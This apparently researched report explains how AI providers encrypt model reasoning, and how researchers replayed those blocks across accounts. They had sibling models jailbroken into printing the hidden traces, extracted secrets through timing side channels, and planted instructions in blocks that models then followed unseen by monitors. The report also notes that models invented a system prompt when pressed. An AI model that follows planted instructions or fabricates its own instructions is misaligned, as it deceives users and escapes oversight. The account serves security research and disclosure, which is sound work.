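Signatures were an optional aid in Gemini 2.5 models, and a client that discarded one got no error. The models returned a signature only when a response included a function call, and attached it to the first part of the response, whatever that part was.

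Google began enforcing the return of signatures with Gemini 3, as Basu Mallick and Schmid (2025) announced on November 25, 2025, in *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*. They argued that in long, multi-step tasks, keeping the "why" behind a decision matters as much as the decision. For function calls, a missing signature now causes a 400 error, the same code that Anthropic uses for altered blocks. For text, Google only recommends returning signatures, and warns that answers may get worse without them.

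The rule for images is less clear. Basu Mallick and Schmid said that a missing signature would also cause an error when the model generates or edits images, but Google's cloud documentation says that Gemini 3 Pro Image does not enforce this. The two platforms may behave differently, or Google may have relaxed the rule.

Google's server finds the last message the user wrote and checks every step after it for missing signatures, but does not check earlier turns. A tool result does not count as a message the user wrote, even though the client sends it in the user's role. If a signature is missing, the error names the function call and its position in the conversation.

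A more recent Korean version of the cloud guide, Google's *사고 서명* ("Thought signatures"), says that Gemini 3 and later models produce signatures even at the lowest reasoning setting. Turning off summaries removes the readable text but leaves the signature. Developers who have never asked to see any reasoning may therefore have a good deal of it in their session logs. With the move from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3, this became true even of conversations that use no tools.

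### A delayed flight and a taxi

In Google's main example, a user asks the model to check the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before departure.

The model first calls a tool that looks up flights, and the server attaches signature A to that call. The client runs the lookup and gets back a result showing that the flight is delayed until noon. It then sends a second request containing the user's message, the tool call with signature A, and the result.

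The model works out that the taxi should come at 10 a.m. and calls the booking tool. This call has signature B. The client books the taxi and sends a third request, which contains the user's message, both calls with their signatures, and both results. The model then replies to the user in text, which ends the turn.

If the client leaves signature A out of the third request, the server rejects the request, even though the flight lookup is finished and the taxi is booked. The server checks both calls because both belong to the current turn. With Gemini 2.5, the server would have accepted the same request. Once the user sends a new message, the server no longer checks either call.

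The model doesn't need to keep its reasoning here because the user's message contains the whole plan. Keeping it matters more in a task like the sales report, but Google applies the same rule to both.

A second example shows the rule for simultaneous calls. When a user asks for the weather in Paris and London, the model makes two calls at once, and only the call for Paris has a signature. The client must send back both calls, then both results. If it puts the Paris result between the two calls, the server returns an error, even though nothing is missing.

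### Developers' objections to the rule

The stricter check broke working software. Many programs call Gemini through an interface that imitates OpenAI's Chat Completions, so developers can switch providers with few changes. OpenAI's format has no field for a thought signature, so Google adds one. A program that copies only OpenAI's original fields drops the signature, and its next request fails.

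A developer raised this problem in a forum thread, *OpenAI API compatibility broken due to thought_signature on `gemini-3-pro-preview`*. They wanted a fix that did not require patching their own client, and suggested that Google use an identifier field already in the OpenAI format. They also argued that a client managing its own conversation should not have to return signatures at all.

In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer also reported trouble with Google's own Agent Development Kit. An agent running on the kit crashed while using tools. The kit appeared to strip out the signatures before saving the agent's conversations in a database, so the server rejected the history when the agent loaded it again.

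Google allows an exception for function calls that its API did not generate, such as those in a conversation started on another company's model. It calls this a last resort because the model performs worse. The exception suggests that Google introduced the check to protect answer quality. A missing signature would not expose the trace anyway.

The developer's objection is reasonable, since Google could have left the choice to the client, as it did for text. But most of the models in the experiments described earlier did better with their previous reasoning, and without an error, a developer whose client drops it would have no clue why an agent had become less reliable.

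### Old signatures and other models

Google tells clients in its current cloud documentation to return a signature within the same conversation, to the same model and in the same Google Cloud project, which groups a customer's requests and bills. If the client edits an earlier turn, changes the model's general instructions partway through, or sends the signature to an incompatible model or project, the request still succeeds, but the server leaves the mismatched reasoning out of the model's context. It keeps the visible text and tool calls. A shortened or damaged signature, however, causes a 400 error.

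Compatibility depends on a model's generation and tier. A Flash-Lite model, from the cheapest tier, cannot use reasoning from a Flash or Pro model, and an older generation cannot use reasoning from a newer one. Compatibility was far broader in July 2026, when Panfilov and colleagues found that all six Gemini models they compared accepted one another's blocks.

Thought signatures never expire. Google presents this as a convenience, because customers can resume a saved conversation much later. But Google also has to keep the ability to decrypt old signatures indefinitely. A signature in a forgotten log does not become harmless with age, so protection against misuse has to come from limits on where the server will accept it.

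Starting with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the server by default keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the model's context. Google advises developers to return each earlier turn in full, including its reasoning, function calls and answer, or to omit it, because a partial turn may make the model perform worse.

### Server storage and the three designs compared

Google recommends its newer interface, the Interactions API, for new projects and for agents. The API separates reasoning from the rest of the response. Each thought step has a signature and may have a summary. Google no longer attaches signatures to ordinary function calls or text.

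Like OpenAI's Responses API, the Interactions API can store the conversation on the provider's servers, so the client never has to handle a signature. How long Google keeps the conversation can depend on the service. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list seven days for a discounted service that runs requests when capacity is available. If the developer manages the history instead, Google says the client must always resend every thought step unchanged, a broader instruction than the one for generateContent.

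Developers can still use either interface with the Gemini 4 models that Google released in November 2026. Google's and OpenAI's customers can therefore avoid handling encrypted reasoning by letting the provider store their conversations, but Anthropic's ordinary API doesn't offer this option.

| Provider | Name of the block | Readable text beside it | Does the client have to return it? | Server-stored mode |
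|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Encrypted reasoning item | A summary, if the client requests one | Expected during a tool loop if OpenAI does not store the conversation; unnecessary if it does | Yes, 30 days by default |
| Anthropic | Thinking block, with the trace in its signature field | A summary; newer models omit it unless the client requests one | Required until the final answer; optional afterwards | Not in its ordinary API |
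| Google | Thought signature | A summary, if the client requests one | In generateContent, required for function calls in the current turn from Gemini 3 on and recommended for text; optional for Gemini 2.5 | Yes, in the Interactions API |

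## Matthew Green's replay tests of May 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tell clients to send encrypted reasoning blocks back unchanged, along with the conversation they came from. In May 2026, Matthew Green sent unchanged blocks to OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers out of order, in other sessions and from other accounts, and the servers accepted them. Green could not reliably get the models to print the hidden text, and he told readers to keep their expectations low.

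### A weekend project

Green is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. According to the profile beside his *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (2026), he has designed and analyzed cryptographic systems for wireless networks, payments and digital content protection. He was connecting OpenClaw, an AI agent, to Claude when he got the signature error described earlier. Until then he had not known that the APIs sent the model's reasoning to the client. He thought that if Anthropic protected the reasoning against tampering, tampering must have security implications, and he set out to find them.

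The work took about twenty hours and five million tokens of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which Green used to run many of the experiments. At one point he had to send OpenAI pictures of his driver's license before Codex would continue. He published the results on May 29 as *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs* (2026) and later changed the title.

### What the blocks seemed to contain

Green could not see either company's code, so he studied the blocks and how the servers responded to changes to them. The blocks grew with the amount of reasoning, and the servers rejected any change to the opaque parts. Authenticated encryption explains both observations well, but the finer details are less certain.

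Green labeled his diagram of a GPT-5.5 block "partly a guess" because he assumed that OpenAI followed Fernet, a public format that packs a version number, a timestamp, a random starting value, the encrypted text and a check value into one string. Fernet has no field for the associated data described earlier. If the guess is right, OpenAI could not have tied a block to an account by adding the account number as associated data. It would have needed a separate key for each account, or an account number inside the encrypted text that the server checked after decryption.

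Anthropic's blocks were more complicated, with several opaque fields. One kind of field was 12 bytes long, the usual length of the nonce in AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305, two common methods of authenticated encryption. Green took this as a hint that Anthropic used one of them, but the length doesn't show which. In the first version of the post, he was also "suspicious" that a 64-byte field might be a digital signature. After further tests, he dropped that idea from the version now on Cryptography Engineering.

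When Panfilov and colleagues described the blocks in August, they cited Green for the general layout because no provider had documented its own format. Much of what outsiders know about the format therefore comes from tests Green ran over one weekend.

### Blocks in the wrong place

Green could not read or alter the blocks, so he tried moving them. He first sent an older block back at a different point in the same session, and the server returned no error. It also returned no error when he put a block into a different session, including one that belonged to a different account. This worked with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

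OpenAI also accepted blocks from one of its models in requests to another. Green wrote that the Claude models "got fussy about this" but gave no details. In July, Panfilov and colleagues found that the Claude models they tested could use one another's blocks, except for Fable 5's, which only Fable 5 could use. Green may have tried different combinations of models, or Anthropic may have changed its rules in between.

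### One key for every customer

The replays between accounts also gave Green a clue about how the companies managed their keys. The server rejected blocks he had altered, so it was checking them, but it accepted an unaltered block from one account in a request from another. To decrypt that block, the server handling the request must have had the key that protected it. The server also cannot have required the block's account to match the account making the request.

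Green concluded that each company was "probably using a single global key" to encrypt and authenticate all the reasoning it sent to clients. This is the simplest explanation, but a company could instead have many keys, label each block with the one it used, and let the server look up that key for anyone who sent the block. Panfilov and colleagues say that some providers' blocks do carry a key label. A stranger could replay a block under either arrangement, so the number of keys doesn't affect the main finding.

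A global key matters to customers under zero data retention, who might reasonably assume that their encrypted blocks are locked separately from everyone else's. The provider stores none of the blocks but keeps one key that opens all of them, and Green believed that the companies did not change this key often. A thief who stole it could read any customer's blocks found in logs or backups. If each account had its own key, a stolen key would expose only one customer, and the provider could destroy a customer's key when they left, making any remaining copies of their blocks unreadable. A provider with a global key can't do that without making all its other customers' blocks unreadable too.

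Green also thought Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were "probably a bit too short". He did not explain why, but the likely reason is that a nonce must never repeat under the same key. If a provider chooses 12-byte nonces at random, the chance of a repeat among *n* blocks encrypted under one key is roughly *n*² / 2⁹⁷, or about 1 in 160,000 for a trillion blocks. A repeat could reveal how two customers' traces differ, and with AES-GCM it could also help someone forge blocks. Separate keys would reduce this small risk further, because each key would protect far fewer blocks.

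Green saw a more immediate danger for companies that build chatbots on these APIs. If a chatbot passes its users' messages to the API without checking them properly, a malicious user might be able to insert a block from their own account, which the model could then treat as its own earlier reasoning. Green advised developers to clean all chat input before sending it to the API.

### A number in another account

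A server can accept a block without showing it to the model. OpenAI's servers routinely omit reasoning from earlier turns when running older models. If a replayed block produced no error, Green could therefore conclude only that decryption had probably succeeded. He still needed evidence that a model had read the text.

In most of Green's attempts, the model responded as if the encrypted block were not there. Occasionally, its answer contained something that could only have come from the block. In the clearest case, Green had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number in one session. He then put the encrypted block from that session into a new session on a different account, and the model's answer included the same number, although he had not asked for it.

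A social security number has nine digits, so the model had at best about a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it. Nothing else in the new session contained the number. The server must therefore have decrypted the first account's reasoning and placed it in the model's context for the second account. One case shows that this could happen, but not how often a model would reveal the reasoning.

Green tried to make it happen at will and mostly failed. He asked a model to think about sensitive information in one session, then tried to get the model to repeat it in another. He found some evidence that the information was in the blocks. But if he had also told the model in the first session not to reveal the information, it usually obeyed even after he moved the block to a new session. The trace may have included the instruction as well as the information.

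The tests also used information that Green had given the model. He noted that he had shown only that text a model would say openly might also end up in encrypted form. He still suspected that someone could extract the blocks' contents, and said he was publishing partly so that others could try. According to an August 11 update on Cryptography Engineering, researchers inspired by the post had turned it into "a real working attack", the recovery by Panfilov and colleagues.

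Green's result also showed that, however a provider manages its keys, the model has to read the trace to continue from it. Anyone who can send a block to a model can therefore try to prompt the model to repeat it, which is why Panfilov and colleagues call the blocks "semi-hidden" at best. Tying blocks to accounts and conversations reduces the number of people who can try.

### What length and timing reveal

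Green also found a way to learn secrets without replaying or decrypting anything. He used a side channel, which is information that a system reveals as a by-product of its work, such as the time a task takes. A reasoning model's side channels include the length of the encrypted block, the number of reasoning tokens billed and the wait before the answer.

In Green's experiment, an application's instructions contained a secret and told the model never to reveal it. Green got the model to do a little hidden work if one bit of the secret was 0 and a lot if it was 1. The visible answer was the same in both cases, so the model broke no rule by giving it, but the amount of reasoning indicated the bit. Green repeated this ten times for each of the eight bits in one byte, for a total of 80 trials. Response times gave nearly the same signal as measurements of the blocks, which matters because a person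 using an ordinary chat window can't see the blocks but can time the answer.

Green called the setup "absurd". He had made the difference in work as large as possible, and he still had to calibrate the measurements before he could tell a short response from a long one. The method is slow because it recovers one bit at a time.

Researchers had already found similar leaks in language models. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that an eavesdropper could classify the topic of a conversation from the sizes and timing of encrypted data packets. It also describes earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who estimated the length of an answer from the total response time and used that to infer details such as the answer's language. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey, adds that a faster response can reveal that a server recently processed a similar prompt. These attacks mostly measure what the system does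 anyway, whereas Green got a much clearer signal by inducing the model to make its workload depend on the secret.

A stronger cipher would not help, because encryption hides a text's content but not how much work went into writing it. A provider could add meaningless data to make all blocks the same length, but in the Claude Code logs described earlier, padding all 5,419 signatures to the length of the longest would have increased their total size from 19.6 MB to about 1.7 GB. Rounding lengths up to a few standard sizes would add less data but also hide less. Neither method would disguise the response time, so the provider would also have to delay quick answers. It would also have to stop reporting exact token counts, which customers use to check their bills.

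Green hoped to use the side channel to extract the companies' own system prompts, the standing instructions they give their models. Codex and Claude Code both refused to help, so he continued with another company's model. After some promising results, he concluded that GPT and Claude have no system prompt when developers use them through the API. The models still claimed to have one and, when pressed, invented a plausible text. The chat products do have system prompts, but he did not test them. He could therefore extract secrets that an application's developer had put in the system prompt, but none belonging to OpenAI or Anthropic.

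### The companies' replies and Green's advice

Green reported the replays and the side channel to both companies through their bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his results, and by the time he sent his scripts it was too late. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either finding but might add a warning for application developers to its documentation.

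Panfilov and colleagues later summarized these replies by saying that the providers had failed to acknowledge any security implications. That summary fits Anthropic's reply better than OpenAI's, which was about whether the results were real. Green called Anthropic's decision "fine", except that it relied on application developers to be careful. He took the two replies as permission to publish.

What Green had shown helps explain the replies. The leaked number was one he had supplied himself, not a stranger's secret. But he had shown that a block from one account could be decrypted for another, which was reason enough to fix the keys without waiting for a more damaging demonstration. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026) dates the first known activity in a campaign to extract its models' reasoning to the first week of July, about five weeks after Green's post.

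Green mainly advised providers to manage their keys better and stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts. He admitted he could not say exactly what harm replays would cause. But he argued that the companies had already decided the reasoning was worth encrypting, so they should encrypt it properly and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them.

He had no comparable remedy for the side channel. A provider could have the model decide whether a request is acceptable before it starts reasoning about a secret, but that decision often requires reasoning too, and the time it takes could also depend on the secret.

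## How the hidden reasoning was recovered in August 2026

On August 10, 2026, Panfilov and seven colleagues published a working version of the attack that Green had been unable to build in May. They recovered reasoning traces from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models, including traces from other people's sessions. Five of the eight researchers work at institutions in Tübingen, Germany: the ELLIS Institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the Tübingen AI Center and the University of Tübingen. The others are from MATS Research, an AI safety research program, the security firm Snyk, and the AI Sequrity Company. They ran their tests in early July and spent about $30,000 on API fees.

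The researchers recovered the reasoning as ordinary customers, without breaking the encryption, stealing a key, or accessing the providers' servers or the models' internal numbers. They sent encrypted reasoning blocks back unaltered, and the provider's server decrypted them with its own key, as it does in every normal conversation. The server then passed the reasoning to a sibling model, another model from the same provider with weaker safeguards, which wrote it out in its visible answer. The model acted as what cryptographers call a decryption oracle, a system that decrypts messages for someone without the key. A stronger cipher would not prevent this attack, because the server would still decrypt the blocks.

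### One block seen from two sides

Panfilov and colleagues illustrate the problem with an arithmetic question. A client asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The visible answer is one line: 8139881 = 1627 × 5003, so the largest is 5003. The client also receives an encrypted reasoning block of 36,180 characters.

The block looks random to the client. Its length suggests that the model did far more work than the answer shows, but the client can't tell whether the model tried divisors one by one, used a cleverer method, or made a mistake and corrected it.

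The same block is ordinary text to the model. It begins with the model testing small primes such as 3, 7, 11 and 13. The number's smallest prime factor is 1627, so testing primes in order would mean rejecting 257 others first. A long trace is therefore unsurprising, even for such a short answer.

In the researchers' demonstration, a sibling model wrote out this reasoning in text the client could read. Their diagram gives both the encrypted block and the recovered text a length of 36,180 characters. That is probably a simplification, because the encoding makes a block about a third longer than the data inside it, so the trace itself was probably closer to 27,000 characters.

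### Four conditions for the recovery

The recovery worked because four conditions held at the same time:

- The server accepted blocks outside the session and account they came from.
- Sibling models could use the blocks.
- The model that received a block saw the reasoning as plain text.
- At least one sibling could be persuaded to write that text out.

Competitors could open an account, generate blocks and recover the reasoning of a provider's best models, which the provider wanted to keep from them. Strangers could recover reasoning about developers' private data from session logs the developers had published. The same four conditions exposed both providers and developers, but some safeguards would have protected only one group.

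### Blocks that worked in any session or account

Green had shown in May that OpenAI and Anthropic accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from other sessions and accounts, and Panfilov and colleagues found that Google did too.

Tying blocks to accounts would have prevented the researchers' scan of public logs, because the servers would have rejected blocks from other people's accounts. The researchers call this the simplest and cheapest fix.

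It would not have protected the providers' own secrets, however, since a competitor could still have replayed blocks from their own account.

Tying each block to its conversation would have made recovery harder. The method depended on moving a single block into another conversation, where the server would have rejected it. The researchers concede that an attacker could still have recovered the reasoning by replaying an entire conversation in order. But this would have been much less practical on a large scale, because the attacker would have needed complete conversations instead of single blocks.

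### Sibling models that could read the blocks

Sharing reasoning between models lets customers switch mid-task, as described earlier, and lets providers move a conversation to another model automatically.

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues tested how far this sharing went, using six models from each company. They put a block from one model into a request to another and recorded whether the second model used the reasoning, which is a stricter test than checking for an error. Six models allow 30 such transfers, counting each direction separately.

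| Company | Models tested | Combinations that worked | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 25 of 30 | No other Claude model tested could use Fable 5's blocks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini | 15 of 30 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini could use only their own blocks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | 30 of 30 | None among these six, but 3.1 Flash Lite could not use blocks from the older 2.5 series |

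If each model had accepted only its own blocks, anyone who wanted Opus 4.8's reasoning would have had to get it from Opus 4.8. The researchers say this is possible but much harder. The strongest models have had more training in refusing such requests, and providers can filter their inputs and outputs, for example by looking for answers that repeat passages of the hidden reasoning. Using a sibling model avoided the strong model's defenses. It could also go unnoticed by staff looking for signs of distillation, because the suspicious requests went to a cheap model and the expensive one received only ordinary questions, or none at all if the block came from a published log.

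Some providers could have enforced this separation with information they already had, since the headers of their blocks name the model that wrote them.

Separating the models would have helped developers less. A competitor gains little from a cheap model's reasoning about how to factor a number, but that model's reasoning about a configuration file can contain the same password as an expensive model's. Logs from the less protected models would have remained readable, since those models could still use their own blocks.

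Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable widely released model at the time, could use the blocks of all five other Claude models in the test, but none of them could use its blocks. Anthropic says in its migration guide for Fable 5 that blocks from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are tied to the model that produced them. Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Fable 5 but is available only to approved customers.

Panfilov and colleagues did not include Fable 5 in their accuracy test. Anthropic's restriction was probably deliberate, since its help page lists limits on moving reasoning to "less capable models with weaker safeguards" among its existing measures against distillation. But in July the company applied this protection only to its newest reasoning. Blocks from Opus 4.8, still a very capable model, worked with every other Anthropic model in the table.

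Among OpenAI's models, all three GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from every other model tested, including the three older ones. The older models could not use blocks from one another or from GPT-5.6. This kept GPT-5.6's reasoning away from the older models, which might have revealed it more readily, but the three GPT-5.6 models could still use one another's blocks.

In May, Green reported on Cryptography Engineering that OpenAI's blocks moved between models more readily than Anthropic's. The table is hard to reconcile with that report, because in July blocks moved between more combinations of Claude models than of OpenAI models. Fable 5 cannot explain the difference, because Anthropic released it eleven days after Green's post. Some older Claude models leave reasoning from earlier turns out of their context, which could have made a successful replay look like a failure.

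### Reasoning that the model must read

A provider returns the reasoning so that the model can continue from it, which requires the model to receive the text in readable form. This is the only condition the provider cannot remove without losing that benefit.

Dropping the reasoning after each answer would leave nothing to recover, but agents would lose their plans between tool calls.

For several models, the server already leaves reasoning from earlier turns out of the context, so the model cannot repeat it, whatever the client asks. This may also be why most of Green's replays had no visible effect.

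If the provider stored the reasoning on its own server, this condition would still hold, but a published session log would contain only a meaningless identifier.

### Siblings with less training in refusal

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their most capable models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues found that the companies' smaller models, built for low cost and speed, often lacked the same defenses. The researchers still had to use a jailbreak, a request that gets around a model's training, but weaker models were much easier to jailbreak.

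The effort required varied between companies. One standard request was enough for the Claude models in the accuracy test. OpenAI's blocks required more varied attempts because even the weakest model that could read all of them was relatively capable. This difference suggests that refusal training at least makes attacks harder.

If every sibling model had refused reliably, the recovery would have failed even with the other three conditions in place. The models in Green's tests mostly obeyed when he told them to keep something secret, but that isn't enough when an attacker can retry with different wording and needs to succeed with only one model.

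The relationship between these safeguards can be written simply. Let *R* be the set of models that can use a particular block, and *D* the set of models that someone can persuade to disclose reasoning. If the block is valid in the attacker's request, recovery is possible when at least one model is in both sets:

R ∩ D ≠ ∅

Tying a block to the model that wrote it reduces *R* to that model. Refusal training makes *D* smaller, but the provider can never be sure that *D* is empty. A provider that lets its models share blocks therefore takes a risk with every release. If a new, cheap model can read old blocks and can easily be prompted to reveal them, it exposes reasoning that had been safe until then, including reasoning in logs that developers published months before.

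The researchers recommend refusal training in addition to binding. That seems right, because the two safeguards fail in different ways. Binding lets a server reject blocks from another account however the request is worded, while a model may refuse one wording and comply with another. But refusal training also works against people who use their own blocks in the correct conversation, where binding cannot help.

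### How closely the recovered text matched the original

The providers do not release the original traces, so the researchers could not compare their recovered text with them. Instead, they compared its length with the token counts the providers use for billing.

They gave 120 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests, to each of 17 models: six from Anthropic, six from OpenAI and five from Google. For each solution, the API reported how many reasoning tokens the model had written. The researchers recovered the trace from its encrypted block and sent the text as ordinary input to the model that had written the original, so that the API would count its tokens. Different models can divide the same text into tokens differently, so a count from another model would not have been comparable. They then calculated a ratio:

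r = tokens in the recovered text / reasoning tokens reported by the API

If the recovered and original traces are the same length, *r* is 1. Panfilov and colleagues report a median *r* of 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of the recovered traces were within 5% of the original length.

These results imply that the siblings were reading the traces. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summaries the providers supply, so the siblings were not merely summarizing. They also cannot have been inventing plausible solutions to the same problems, because a model that had not seen the original would have no information about whether it was 800 tokens long or 8,000, and could hardly have matched its length so often.

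A matching count is much weaker evidence that the wording is accurate. If a sibling left out 100 tokens and made up 100 others, the ratio would still be 1. A close paraphrase could also have the right length, and a wrong digit might not change the count. The test also depends on providers reporting reasoning tokens accurately, which the researchers think is a reasonable assumption because customers pay for those tokens.

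The style of the recovered text provides some separate evidence that the sibling was copying. In one example, GPT-5's recovered reasoning had the same number of tokens as the original and was barely readable. It began "We need need comply" and continued in clipped phrases with many small words missing. Other researchers had already reported similar language in the reasoning of OpenAI's models. A sibling that was paraphrasing or inventing the text would probably have written more normal English.

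In the paper, Panfilov and colleagues call the siblings "fuzzy" decoders and say that, without the originals, they could not completely verify the text. But in their summary on Snyk's research site, they write that the recovered text "can be treated as the original", which is fair for most purposes. A competitor training a model on thousands of traces would lose little from an occasional wrong word, and a person reading one trace would still see how the model had reached its answer. However, one wrong character would make an access key useless, and the token count would probably not reveal the error.

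The test also provides little evidence about the longest traces. The researchers set a limit of 12,000 tokens, and traces that reached it are bunched together on their chart. OpenAI says that its models can write tens of thousands of tokens before answering. A sibling copying a text of that length has more chances to skip a passage or lose its place. The test problems were also all of one kind, whereas the published session logs contained many kinds of work.

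The providers had blocked the recovery by the time the paper appeared, so nobody can now repeat the test in the same way. But Anthropic supports the researchers' claim that models could disclose encrypted reasoning. It acknowledges on its help page that users could make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier part of a conversation.

### Planted instructions and withheld detail

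Replay could also expose harmful information and let a third party plant instructions for the model. Providers train models to keep harmful detail out of their answers, but they are reluctant to train the reasoning, for the monitoring reasons described earlier. A trace can therefore contain harmful detail that the model deliberately left out of its answer, and Panfilov and colleagues recovered an example from Opus 4.8. They also showed, with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, that a third party could plant an instruction inside an encrypted block and share the session that contained it. If someone else continued the session, the model could mistake the instruction for its own earlier reasoning and follow it. Neither the user nor a monitoring program that read only the visible conversation would notice. The researchers gave only a few examples of each problem, enough to show that both were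 possible but not how often an attempt would succeed. Tying blocks to accounts would have stopped a stranger's planted instructions from reaching the model, but users could still have recovered harmful detail from reasoning they had prompted themselves.

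## Passwords and keys found in published session logs

Panfilov and colleagues also collected 6,708 agent runs that developers had published on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. They decoded 315,320 encrypted reasoning blocks from the session logs. Outside benchmark runs, they found 126 different credentials, including 62 API keys, which let a program use an online service, and 33 passwords.

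### Why cleaned logs still contain secrets

Researchers publish session logs so that others can check their results. The logs also let others continue a long run from where the agent stopped instead of paying to repeat it. PostTrainBench, which tests how well agents can train other models, shares its raw sessions for reproducibility.

Other developers publish logs without fully intending to. In one recovered trace, GPT-5.3-Codex had just saved a developer's whole project to version control. The model wrote that an automatic script had added session logs to the project. It considered removing them but left them in because the developer had asked it to save everything.

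Careful developers remove secrets from session logs before publishing them. They can search for passwords they know, or run a scanner that looks for the key formats of common services. Neither method works inside an encrypted block, and because the server rejects altered blocks, the developer can only delete the whole block.

### How the researchers searched for private data

The researchers looked for runs by Claude, GPT and Gemini models, but decoded blocks only from GPT models (237,209) and Claude models (78,111), so the scan produced no figures for Gemini.

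The researchers used a language model to list anything in the decoded traces that should not be exposed, from names and passwords to file paths. They designed this first pass to catch too much. It flagged 27,165 blocks, or 8.6%, but many of the 76,778 items in them were placeholders or the names of settings without their values.

A second pass, also by a language model, separated genuine items from the rest. It left 1,028 blocks with at least one genuine item (0.3% of all blocks), from 328 runs (4.9% of all runs). The share of runs is much higher because an average run had 47 blocks, and one block is enough to expose a genuine item. That share is also more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a log.

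Both figures include benchmark runs, where much of the personal data is invented, and the researchers do not give separate rates for real user sessions. The block figure could also be too low, because the second pass produced judgments for only 6,950 of the 27,165 flagged blocks, and the paper does not explain what happened to the rest.

### Reconciling the published counts

The paper reports several totals, which differ in what they include. After the researchers merged repeated copies of the same value, they had 941 distinct items:

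| Type of item | All runs | Genuine user sessions | Genuine sessions, found only in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| – API keys | 69 | 62 | 11 |
| – Passwords | 72 | 33 | 2 |
| – Access tokens | 30 | 24 | 3 |
| – Private keys | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Technical identifiers | 363 | 351 | 30 |
| Other | 29 | 23 | 5 |
| Total | 941 | 704 | 64 |

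Access tokens are strings that prove a user or program has logged in. Private keys are secret files used to log in to servers or sign data.

The paper's headline figures of 367 personal items and 182 credentials cover all runs, including benchmarks. Its total of 912 also includes technical identifiers but excludes the "other" category. Its total of 704 includes every category, but only from genuine user sessions.

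About 40% of those 704 items are file or repository paths. A path can reveal a username or how a company organizes its systems, but nobody can log in with it. Under the instructions for the second pass, a file path did not count as genuine, but a whole group of flagged values was kept if any one of them was genuine, which may be why the paths got through.

In their summary on Snyk's research site, Panfilov and colleagues give the figure 704 in a caption about credentials and personal data. This makes the result sound worse than it was, because genuine sessions contained 330 items of those two kinds.

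Leaving out benchmark runs removes almost half the personal information, including all nine payment cards. ClawBench, a test of everyday online tasks such as booking a flight, gives agents the details of an invented person called Alex Green, including a passport and a payment card. Only seven of the 69 API keys came solely from benchmark runs, so the other 62 remain. The researchers add that excluding benchmarks may also leave out some real data, because people running them may have exposed their own.

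### Whether the keys still worked

Press reports called the keys live, but the researchers do not report testing any of them, which would have meant using other people's accounts.

The second pass checked only a value's form, such as whether a key had the right prefix followed by random-looking characters. Its instructions were to count a well-formed key even if the trace described it as revoked, expired or just for testing, and to count doubtful cases as genuine. The 62 API keys are therefore strings that look like real keys, and nobody has published how many of them worked.

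The researchers use the word "live" themselves, for the credentials in one example and a database address in another. Neither description mentions a test.

### When a clean-up request exposes the secrets

The researchers found that secrets often entered the reasoning when a user asked an agent to remove them.

Suppose the shop from the earlier example wants to publish its sales-report software, along with the agent's session log. A developer first asks the agent to remove any secrets from the project. The agent opens a settings file that contains a database password and an API key, and the log records the file's contents as readable text.

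In its reasoning trace, the model lists both secrets and the placeholder for each. It then edits the file and tells the developer that it has replaced two secrets. Neither the project nor the model's answer now contains either secret.

The log has two copies of each secret, one in the readable contents of the settings file and one in the encrypted block. The developer searches the log for the password and the key and deletes the readable copies. A second search finds nothing, so the developer publishes the log with both secrets still in the encrypted block.

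Asking the agent to remove secrets from the log can add another encrypted copy of them, because the model rereads the conversation and may list the secrets again in its reasoning.

Panfilov and colleagues found a real session in which GPT-5.2 Codex listed the API keys it had to remove before a project went onto GitHub. In another session, a user pasted an API key into the chat. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out the whole key in its reasoning, followed by a reminder not to repeat it in the answer.

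Ordinary work also exposed private data. GPT-5 Codex repeated the usernames and passwords for two databases to fill in a settings file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went through a list of people with their hair treatments and the prices, apparently a salon's customers. People on such a list may never learn that someone used an agent on their data or published the log.

### Items missing from the visible history

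Of the 704 items from genuine sessions, 64 appeared only in the reasoning. Sixteen of these were credentials and 24 were file or repository paths.

The researchers suggest two explanations. The user may have removed the item from the readable text before publishing the log, as in the shop example. Or the item may have come from the model's memory, in which case the user never saw it in that session. In one trace, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 was working out which database a program used and recalled the address of a different server from memory. The researchers do not report how many of the 64 items had each cause.

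The decoding model may also have miscopied some keys, a possibility the researchers do not discuss. If it got one character of a key wrong, the result would match nothing in the log and would look like a hidden item.

The other 640 items, including 51 of the 62 API keys, also appeared elsewhere in the logs, which is some evidence that such errors were uncommon. The recovery moved a block into a new conversation, so the decoding model should not have been able to copy from the log's readable text. It must usually have reproduced even long, random-looking keys correctly. This is better evidence of accurate wording than the token counts described earlier, at least for short passages.

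Anyone could have found 110 of the 126 credentials by reading the logs, without decoding anything. In these logs, the weakness in the encryption exposed at most 16 more. Panfilov and colleagues argue that cleaning the readable text would not have protected the users, because all 62 API keys would still have been in the encrypted blocks. Their point matters most for careful developers, who had good reason to think they had removed everything.

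### Earlier evidence from open models

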